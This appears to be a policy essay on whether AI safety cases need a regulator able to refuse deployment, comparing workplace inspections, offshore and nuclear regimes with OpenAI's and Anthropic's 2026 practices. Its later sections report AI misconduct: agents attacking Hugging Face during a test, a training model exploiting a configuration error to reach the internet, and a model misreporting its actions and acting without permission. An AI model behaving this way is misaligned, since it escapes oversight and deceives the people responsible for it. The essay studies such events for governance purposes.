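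The refusal can also come from someone other than a regulator. Network Rail used a contract to keep West Coast Railways off its track before ORR acted. A company's board can refuse to release a model, and an insurer can refuse to cover it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) discusses research which found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators on how well they govern risk, not only on whether they meet the legal minimum.

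Kierans and colleagues also argue that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force in the United States, because courts decide negligence by asking what was reasonable. In 1932, a court held a tugboat's owner at fault because the boat had no working radio receiver, even though tugboats commonly went without one. A developer that ignored a serious warning in its own safety case might similarly be found negligent if somebody sued.

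Liability gives the developer a reason to listen before the release, but a court can rule only afterwards. Liability also works badly for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay out more than its assets and insurance cover, and beyond that point a worse disaster costs it nothing extra. US law caps the liability of nuclear operators at the insurance available to the industry, and Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that the cap does not limit the harm itself.

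A safety case can affect an expensive decision without a regulator if someone else is able and willing to refuse. A board might be, but it answers to investors who want the revenue. Customers can buy elsewhere, but few could judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon, and most victims would probably not be customers.

### Inspections with and without penalties

No experiment seems to have compared safety cases backed by a regulator's powers with safety cases that nobody can enforce. The closest evidence is research on ordinary workplace inspections, because only some of them lead to penalties.

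California's safety regulator chose some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used data from 1996 to 2006 to compare how injuries changed at 409 of these workplaces and at 409 similar ones that had not been inspected. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%, according to the US Department of Labor's appraisal of the paper. Sales, employment and firm survival did not change.

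The researchers didn't know which workplaces had been in the draw but weren't selected, so they built their comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and other features. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected workplaces they visited. The Department of Labor therefore treated the study as non-experimental, despite the word "randomized" in its title, and rated its evidence as moderate.

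The same three researchers later studied inspections that the federal regulator had assigned by lottery among some of the most dangerous workplaces in the country. The sample contained 13,251 of these workplaces from 2001 to 2010. Being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the chosen workplaces, and the estimated reduction among those they inspected was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection.

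Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, calls this result highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence, because it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). If the effect is real, inspections prevent serious injuries cheaply. Each inspection cost the regulator about $3,400, which would work out to roughly $4,250 for each serious injury avoided.

Neither study shows whether penalties were responsible. In *Policy Can Improve Occupational Health and Safety*, Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016) reviewed 43 studies and found strong evidence that inspections reduce injuries when they lead to penalties. They also found that inspections without penalties had no effect. The Safety Mag reported the evidence for this second finding as strong, while a labour blog's *Research: Penalties make workplaces safer* (2015) reported it as moderate.

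This result may overstate how much enforcement helps, because inspectors don't penalise workplaces at random. They penalise the ones with the worst hazards, which have the most room to improve. Some of these would have had fewer injuries the next year even without a penalty, because an unusually bad year is often followed by a more normal one. A fair test would compare two groups of workplaces where inspectors found the same breaches but fined only one group.

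The most recent review has similar problems. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled 12 studies and estimated that inspected workplaces had a 25% lower risk of injury (confidence interval 3% to 43%). Results varied enormously between studies, and the two newest gave a combined reduction of only 11%. Schubert and colleagues found that high penalties seemed to work better than low ones, and inspections with legal orders better than those without. They warn against generalising from this, because orders and fines may be needed only for companies that ignore an inspector's letter.

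Inspections probably reduce injuries somewhat, and probably more when the inspector can impose consequences. The size of the effect is much less certain. Public Health Law Research reports that a 2013 Cochrane review judged the evidence to be low or very low quality.

#### From injuries to disasters

It is hard to know how far these findings apply to the major accidents that safety cases are meant to prevent. If each workplace in the Californian study had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a major accident each year, the 409 inspected workplaces would have had about 0.4 major accidents between them in ten years. At the same rate, the 13,251 workplaces in the larger study would have had about five in four years, which is too few to detect a 4% reduction.

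Fewer injuries don't necessarily mean a lower risk of disaster either. Injury rates at BP's US refineries had been falling before an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken the improvement for a sign that it was controlling its major hazards. Companies reduce ordinary injuries with guardrails, training and protective clothing, which do little to stop a tower from overflowing with petrol.

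The inspection studies suggest, more narrowly, that companies respond when an official can check on them and penalise them. A power to demand better analysis of a rare accident might similarly improve the analysis, but only if the official could tell good analysis from bad.

### Persuasion with sanctions in reserve

Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, argued in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation* that regulators should not impose as many penalties as possible, even if penalties work.

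They started from the observation that companies have mixed motives. Some care about behaving responsibly, some care only about money, and many care about both. A regulator that punishes everyone will annoy the responsible companies, which may stop volunteering information and call their lawyers. The others will take advantage of a regulator that only persuades. So a regulator should begin with persuasion, become harsher if the company refuses to cooperate, and go back to persuasion when the company improves.

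Ayres and Braithwaite drew the regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion is at the wide base, because most cases should end there. Warnings, civil penalties and prosecution come next, and suspending and revoking the company's licence are at the narrow top. Persuasion works better when the regulator can threaten harsher measures, so a regulator with severe powers can be friendly most of the time.

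The middle of the enforcement pyramid also matters. If a regulator can only talk to a company or revoke its permission to operate, a company like Network Rail may not believe the threat to revoke, but a notice about one dangerous junction is quite believable. AISI has only the base of the pyramid, where a regulator talks to companies. California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty, which is in the middle, but the penalty is small for a large developer and there is no stronger sanction above it.

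The evidence for this theory is mixed. An earlier review, which the Institute for Work & Health summarised, found strong evidence that actual penalties reduce injuries, but only limited to mixed evidence that the threat of penalties does. This is a problem for Ayres and Braithwaite's theory because it relies on the threat of sanctions kept in reserve.

The threat may be stronger in a permissioning regime, though. Most ordinary employers can expect to go years without seeing an inspector, so they may not think about penalties until they receive one. An offshore operator knows that HSE will read its safety case and that it can't produce gas until HSE accepts the case. The theory also allows regulators to use the severe sanctions, since companies would eventually stop believing in sanctions that were never used.

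Some evidence supports combining persuasion with punishment. Schubert and colleagues cite a US study in which inspections and advisory visits together seemed to reduce deaths more than inspections alone, while higher average penalties made no clear difference. They conclude that advice together with the prospect of severe penalties could improve safety.

Much of the benefit of enforcement for safety cases may therefore come from conversations in which nobody mentions it. An ONR inspector who asks why a company has assumed that two pumps won't fail together will get a serious answer, because she may be able to withhold permission. If an AISI researcher asked a developer an equally good question, she would get a serious answer only if the developer was interested.

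### Powers without the people to use them

On 21 August 2009, a well blew out in the Montara oil field, off the north-west coast of Australia. It leaked oil and gas into the Timor Sea for more than ten weeks. The drilling rig eventually caught fire, but everyone on board had already got off safely.

Australia had an offshore safety case regime, and the operator PTTEP Australasia also needed approval for its work on wells. An official inquiry found in 2010 that the company had not followed sensible oilfield practice, and that the well lacked the barriers needed to keep the oil in. It also criticised the Northern Territory's Department of Resources, which was responsible for approving the well work, for doing so little checking that it was unlikely to discover the company's poor practices.

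So the department had the power to refuse approval, but it did not know enough about what it was approving to use that power. Its approval may have done harm if it reassured people at the company that somebody else had checked. Different regulators were also responsible for the safety of the rig and the integrity of the well, which makes Montara a poor test of safety cases as such. Australia later put both under a single national regulator.

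Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studied several major industrial accidents, would not have been surprised. In *Explaining "Safety Case"* (2012), he described five features of a proper safety case regime:

- the company has a system for identifying and controlling its hazards;
- it has to make its case to a regulator;
- the regulator is competent and independent;
- the workforce is involved; and
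- the company has a general legal duty to control the risk.

A voluntary AI safety case could have the first of these and perhaps the fourth. Parliament can require companies to make their case to a regulator and can impose a general duty on them, but it can't create a competent regulator just by passing an Act. Buhl and colleagues, citing Hopkins, suggest that regulators may have to pay unusually high salaries to attract experts from industry. That would be particularly expensive in AI, where the companies under review pay extremely well.

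The American law professor Rena Steinzor used the same problem as an argument against safety cases. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, some people wanted the United States to copy the North Sea system. In *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011), Steinzor argued that this would be a mistake, partly because American regulators had too few resources to examine safety cases properly, and partly because the public usually could not see them. A regulator with too few staff might do better with specific rules, because inspectors can quickly check whether a company has followed them.

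Her objection about secrecy also applies to AI. A safety case for a frontier model may describe weaknesses that an attacker could use, so the developer has a good reason to keep parts of it private. Outsiders would then have to trust the regulator's judgement, and they could not easily tell if the regulator were weak.

Hopkins and Steinzor both suggest that the power to block a model would achieve little if AISI or a new regulator had only a few people to read the safety cases. But this is a better argument for hiring experts than for withholding the power. AISI already has many of the relevant skills, so Britain is closer to having a competent reviewer than to having one that can block a model.

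### Whether safety cases work at all

A more basic objection is that nobody has shown that safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence, and that it is hard to produce because the accidents are rare. Most practitioners think safety cases are effective, but many of them write or review safety cases for a living. Sujan et al. (2016) cite Steinzor and Leveson on the lack of evidence that safety cases are an effective tool for regulators.

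*Safety cases: success or failure?* takes the spread of safety cases into new industries as a sign of their worth. This spread suggests that regulators like them, but regulators might like them for other reasons. A safety case makes the company do most of the work and gives officials a document to cite after an accident.

*Safety cases: An impending crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) suggests that researchers first establish what people need from safety cases, then work out the steps by which a safety case is supposed to meet those needs, and only then measure whether it does. Researchers would then not have to wait for disasters to find out whether safety cases work. For example, they could plant errors in a set of safety cases and count how many each group of reviewers found. They could also check how often a company changed its design after an objection, and whether it did so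 more often when the objector could refuse permission.

Until somebody does this, the lack of evidence is a problem for both sides. If writing a safety case does nothing for safety, the power to reject one will mostly improve the documents. The offshore and nuclear regulators could still prevent accidents by inspecting sites and stopping dangerous work, and people might wrongly credit safety cases for what the inspectors achieved.

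The same uncertainty makes voluntary safety cases harder to defend. Britain's nuclear and offshore industries have safety cases, legal duties, inspectors and powers to stop operations. Nobody can say how much each contributes to their safety record, so an AI company that adopts only the safety case can't assume that it has adopted the part that works.

### Starting with disclosure

Buhl and colleagues offer a reasonable answer to some of these problems by proposing to start with compulsory disclosure and no power to block a model. Provisional review bodies could advise at first and take on decision-making powers later. The government would expand those powers only if there were evidence that future models posed serious risks.

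Letting a regulator read safety cases before it has the power to reject them has advantages. There is no agreement yet on what a good AI safety case looks like, so a regulator that had to accept or reject one now might reject a sound argument or accept a bad one. Its staff would learn a lot from reading a few dozen first. Developers might also be more open if nothing they wrote could delay a release.

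The main difficulty is deciding when to move to the next stage. Much of the evidence that a model was dangerous would come from the developer's safety case, and the developer would know that a frank one could lead to stricter regulation for the whole industry. A regulator that could not demand the underlying test results might never see the evidence that would justify giving it more powers.

Waiting also makes the powers harder to use once they exist. By the time a government decided it needed to block a certain kind of model, hospitals and banks might have built their systems around it. The legislation could also take years, as the UK's promised AI bill has.

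Parliament could avoid some of this by passing both stages in one Act. Developers would have to submit safety cases from the start, and lying in one would be an offence, as it already is under the 1974 Act. The regulator could demand the evidence behind a claim and bring in outside experts to check it. The Act would also give the regulator the power to refuse or suspend deployment, but this power would come into force on a fixed later date unless Parliament voted to delay it.

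The EU did something similar with its AI Act. The duties on developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later. Developers had that year to practise, and they knew from the beginning that the duties would become enforceable.

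## Safety cases that AI developers write for themselves

Parliament has passed no such Act for frontier AI, so a developer that writes a safety case also decides who reviews it and what happens if the reviewer objects. Two of the largest developers have published something close to a safety case. In September 2026 OpenAI set out how it wants to write safety cases for training its most capable models. Anthropic publishes risk reports, which assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe.

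| | OpenAI's safety case for a training run | Anthropic's February 2026 risk report |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The training team | Anthropic |
| Who reviews it | Another employee, then senior leaders | METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed one section |
| What it informs | Whether to start or continue the run | Anthropic's view of models already on sale |
| Who can refuse | Any of the senior leaders | Only Anthropic |

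### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September. The paper calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier model continues reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, and it published guidelines for writing a safety case rather than a finished one.

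A Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* by 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure. After the training team writes its case, another employee writes a "dissent report" identifying flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team must respond to this report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the training run. OpenAI must also have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if someone later finds a problem that undermines the case.

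The dissent report is a good idea because it gives somebody the job of arguing that the AI system is unsafe, whereas the Nimrod safety case was written to show that the aircraft was safe.

But that person works for OpenAI and may worry about the consequences. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with their safety concerns. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking openly, which could be true even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

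The veto is a real power to refuse, and it is unusually strict in that a single doubtful leader can stop a run. But a chief executive who disagrees with the head of safety's veto can try to persuade the head of safety, appoint a new one, or change the guidelines. A nuclear company that disagrees with an ONR inspector can try persuasion or go to court, but it can't appoint a different inspector.

In 2024 OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee the power to delay a release until the model meets safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. The committee is now part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and is the closest thing OpenAI has to an outside body that can refuse a release.

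It is hard to tell how much the committee does in practice. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with that group and overseen by the committee.

The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal use or public release, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Researchers usually expect a safety case to cover deployment (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026) or both development and deployment (Buhl and colleagues). OpenAI had a good reason to start with training, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test. By November it also required a safety review before a model moved from research to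 internal use, and another before release.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought the guidelines would be a big improvement on current practice if OpenAI followed all of them, but he doubted that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He wanted the board and ordinary technical staff to have vetoes too.

### Anthropic's risk report

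In one section of its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model, and any less capable model, had a very low chance of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic gave the report and some unpublished material to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Anthropic's evidence included an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and such questions are hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also didn't account for the possibility that a model could greatly speed up AI research before it could automate all of it.

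METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied mostly on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated an important field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

HSE accepts an offshore safety case when it finds a reasoned case in the document, and METR could not find one in Anthropic's document. An offshore operator with the same gap could not have started production, even if every inspector believed the platform was safe. Anthropic had been selling Opus 4.6 for about three months when METR published its review in May.

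Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR also reviewed the expected changes. In its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found the conclusion inadequately supported. Anthropic did not have to act on this finding. METR recommended a larger survey and evidence that would give earlier warning, which may improve Anthropic's next report.

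In April, Anthropic strengthened the review process by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. This will make it harder for managers to pick a friendly reviewer, but the reviewer still has no veto.

### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence that a developer will sometimes stop expensive work without an order from a regulator.

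After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the attack and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the "critical" threshold for cyber capability. The company said its stricter security standards had caused significant costs and delays. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

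On 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed training on 1 October, after testing its defences and repairing the weaknesses it found. The public learned of the restart on 23 October.

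In between, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to thezvi's post on the decision, OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more often dishonest about what it had done than its predecessor, and more inclined to push ahead with a task without asking the user for permission.

This last decision is the most impressive, because OpenAI made it before release, based on its own researchers' tests. It doesn't clearly show that safety can outweigh profit, though, because customers don't want a model that misreports its own actions, and OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. OpenAI also hoped to train later models from the same base, so it did not expect to lose all of the work.

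The pauses are harder to explain commercially, but they came after something had gone wrong, and an earlier warning had not led to a pause. Months before the July attack, two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models would come out on time, and the tests continued. The employees spoke anonymously, but the reporters saw the messages.

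OpenAI also decided for itself when each pause should end, whereas West Coast Railways could not have lifted its own ban by declaring its trains safe. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

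OpenAI was also under some legal pressure when it acted. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August and was talking publicly about recalls in September. Nobody outside the company can say whether the pauses would have happened, or how long they would have lasted, if no government had been watching.

### Pledges that the company can change

Anthropic once pledged in its safety policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

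The company's reason was that a pause by one developer might make the world less safe if others carried on with weaker protections and took the lead. This argument is serious because a developer that stopped alone would give up most of its influence over the technology and might delay a dangerous model by only a few months.

However, the new policy serves one purpose of the pledge less well. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop these policies with METR in 2023, describes the original goal as creating "forcing functions". If a company has promised not to train a model with certain capabilities until it has certain safeguards, its staff have a strong reason to build the safeguards quickly, but only while they believe the company would keep its promise. Under the new policy, the promise is weakest when competitors are close, which is also when managers are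 most tempted to skimp on safeguards.

The change also affected people outside the company, who had no remedy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. By 8 July Anthropic had revised the policy to version 3.4, and some of the revisions, such as the trust's new role in reviews, made it stricter.

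Anthropic dropped the pledge but still withheld its Mythos model that spring because of cyber risks. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, accepted that the decision might have been responsible but objected that the public was relying on the discretion of a few executives.

OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it promises to announce the change and to stay more protective than the rival. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI presented this as a tightening of its standards, and it may be one, but the company could also loosen its limits when its models reach them.

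Both companies' worry about competitors is a reason to want a law. Regulation 17 has no exception for an oil company with less careful rivals, and doesn't need one, because those rivals must get their safety cases accepted too. OpenAI seems to agree. According to the machine-assisted summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it argued on 1 December that a company holding back alone can fall behind, and proposed thresholds that every developer would have to justify crossing. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Unless a law backs it, members can presumably leave if they dislike a standard.

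### Substitutes for a regulator

If no regulator can refuse, other people might be able to make a developer take its reviewers seriously.

| Substitute | Who can act | Before or after harm? | Can it stop a model? | Can the developer withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Organisations the developer invites in | Before | No | Yes, when the contract allows |
| Auditors | A firm the developer hires | Mostly before | No | Yes, unless a law requires the audit |
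| Civil liability | Injured people and some public officials | Mostly after | Only if a court orders it | No |
| Insurers | Companies that cover the developer | Before | No, unless cover is compulsory | Yes, by going without cover |
| Large customers | Businesses and public bodies | Either | Only for their own use | Yes, by giving up the sale |
| Publicity | Reviewers, employees and journalists | Mostly after | No | No, but it can limit what they know |

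#### Embedded evaluators

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will work inside the company as assessors. Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Critics told NPR the programme fell well short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the arrangements.

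According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its findings, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

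These terms provide reasonably well for honest disagreement. Apollo could say publicly that OpenAI's argument is weak, and readers would know if something important was missing. But OpenAI could still go ahead with the model and decline to renew the agreement after four months.

The verifier on an oil platform can't shut anything down either, but HSE can if the safety measures are inadequate.

#### Auditors

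An auditor would check a developer's claims against the evidence, then sign an opinion or refuse to. OpenAI promises in its guidelines to give auditors enough access to verify its safety cases, and the White House accord commits six companies to appointing an external auditor. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, also endorsed the two California bills on assessors and auditors in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, and admitted that frontier developers "largely set their own rules" for managing these risks.

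When a financial auditor refuses to approve a company's accounts, the company can be in serious trouble, because the law requires audited accounts and lenders read them. An AI auditor's refusal does not yet have this effect, because the developer could publish a rebuttal, release the model, and hire a different auditor the following year. A modest law could change this without creating a regulator that reads every safety case, for example by banning a release until an approved auditor has signed off.

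#### Civil liability

Unlike with the voluntary arrangements, a developer can't opt out of being sued. Courts usually award damages after the harm has happened, but they can sometimes order a company to stop something before it causes harm.

In late September Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order halting the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved OpenAI's safeguards. If the court agreed, an outside body would be refusing to let the work continue, and OpenAI would have to obey or appeal. OpenAI responded that it was open to working with states on rules for the whole industry. Commentators questioned whether the case could survive a free speech defence, and thezvi was unsure it had merit.

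A judge also reviews differently from a safety regulator. Judges rule on the dispute in front of them, using evidence from two opposing sides. They need a legal ground to intervene, and writing a weak safety case is not in itself a legal wrong.

#### Insurers

An insurer that thought a model too dangerous could raise the developer's premium or refuse to cover it. This would matter a great deal in the nuclear industry, because the 1965 Act requires licensees to have insurance or some other approved means of paying claims. An AI developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could pay claims itself. There is no prominent example of an insurer changing a frontier developer's mind about a release. Insurers also have little data for pricing the risk, because they rely on past losses and the worst losses that frontier AI might cause have not happened.

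#### Large customers

A bank or government department can refuse to buy a model until it has seen a convincing safety case. A refusal immediately loses the developer revenue, before most of the harm occurs. But it covers only that customer, and even the US government does not act as a single buyer. In 2026 Anthropic signed a new agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, even though the Pentagon had blacklisted the company, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

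A hospital would also want to know whether a model gives its patients wrong advice, but it has much less reason to ask whether the model could help an attacker break into someone else's network.

#### Publicity

Every other substitute works partly through publicity, because a reviewer without legal powers can usually only tell people what it has found. Altman made his promise about evaluators after details of the Hugging Face attack became public. But OpenAI did not have to change the November programme when researchers complained that it broke the promise.

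Publicity also depends on people inside the company being willing to talk. The two employees raised their warning about testing privately, as most companies would want them to, and it did not become public until late September, more than two months after the attack. If the press had reported it in the spring, OpenAI might have felt obliged to respond.

### When Washington shut down a model

In June 2026, the US government revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model because of security fears, according to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government used an export control order, which kept Anthropic's frontier models offline for nineteen days. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to selected companies for two weeks at the government's request.

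So a developer's disagreement is not always final, even where no law requires a safety case. The government also has a framework under which developers give it access to new models for up to 30 days before release. Hyperdimensional, a former White House staffer's blog, called the arrangement a de facto licensing regime and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence.

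That uncertainty makes the power a poor substitute for British safety regulators' powers. HSE's inspectors must explain why they want an offshore safety case revised, and the company can appeal. De Mooy found no published criteria, fixed timetable or clear legal basis for the American reviews, and the White House planned to keep the framework secret. A company facing such a review could write an excellent safety case without knowing whether it addressed the officials' concerns, so lobbying them might be a better use of its time.
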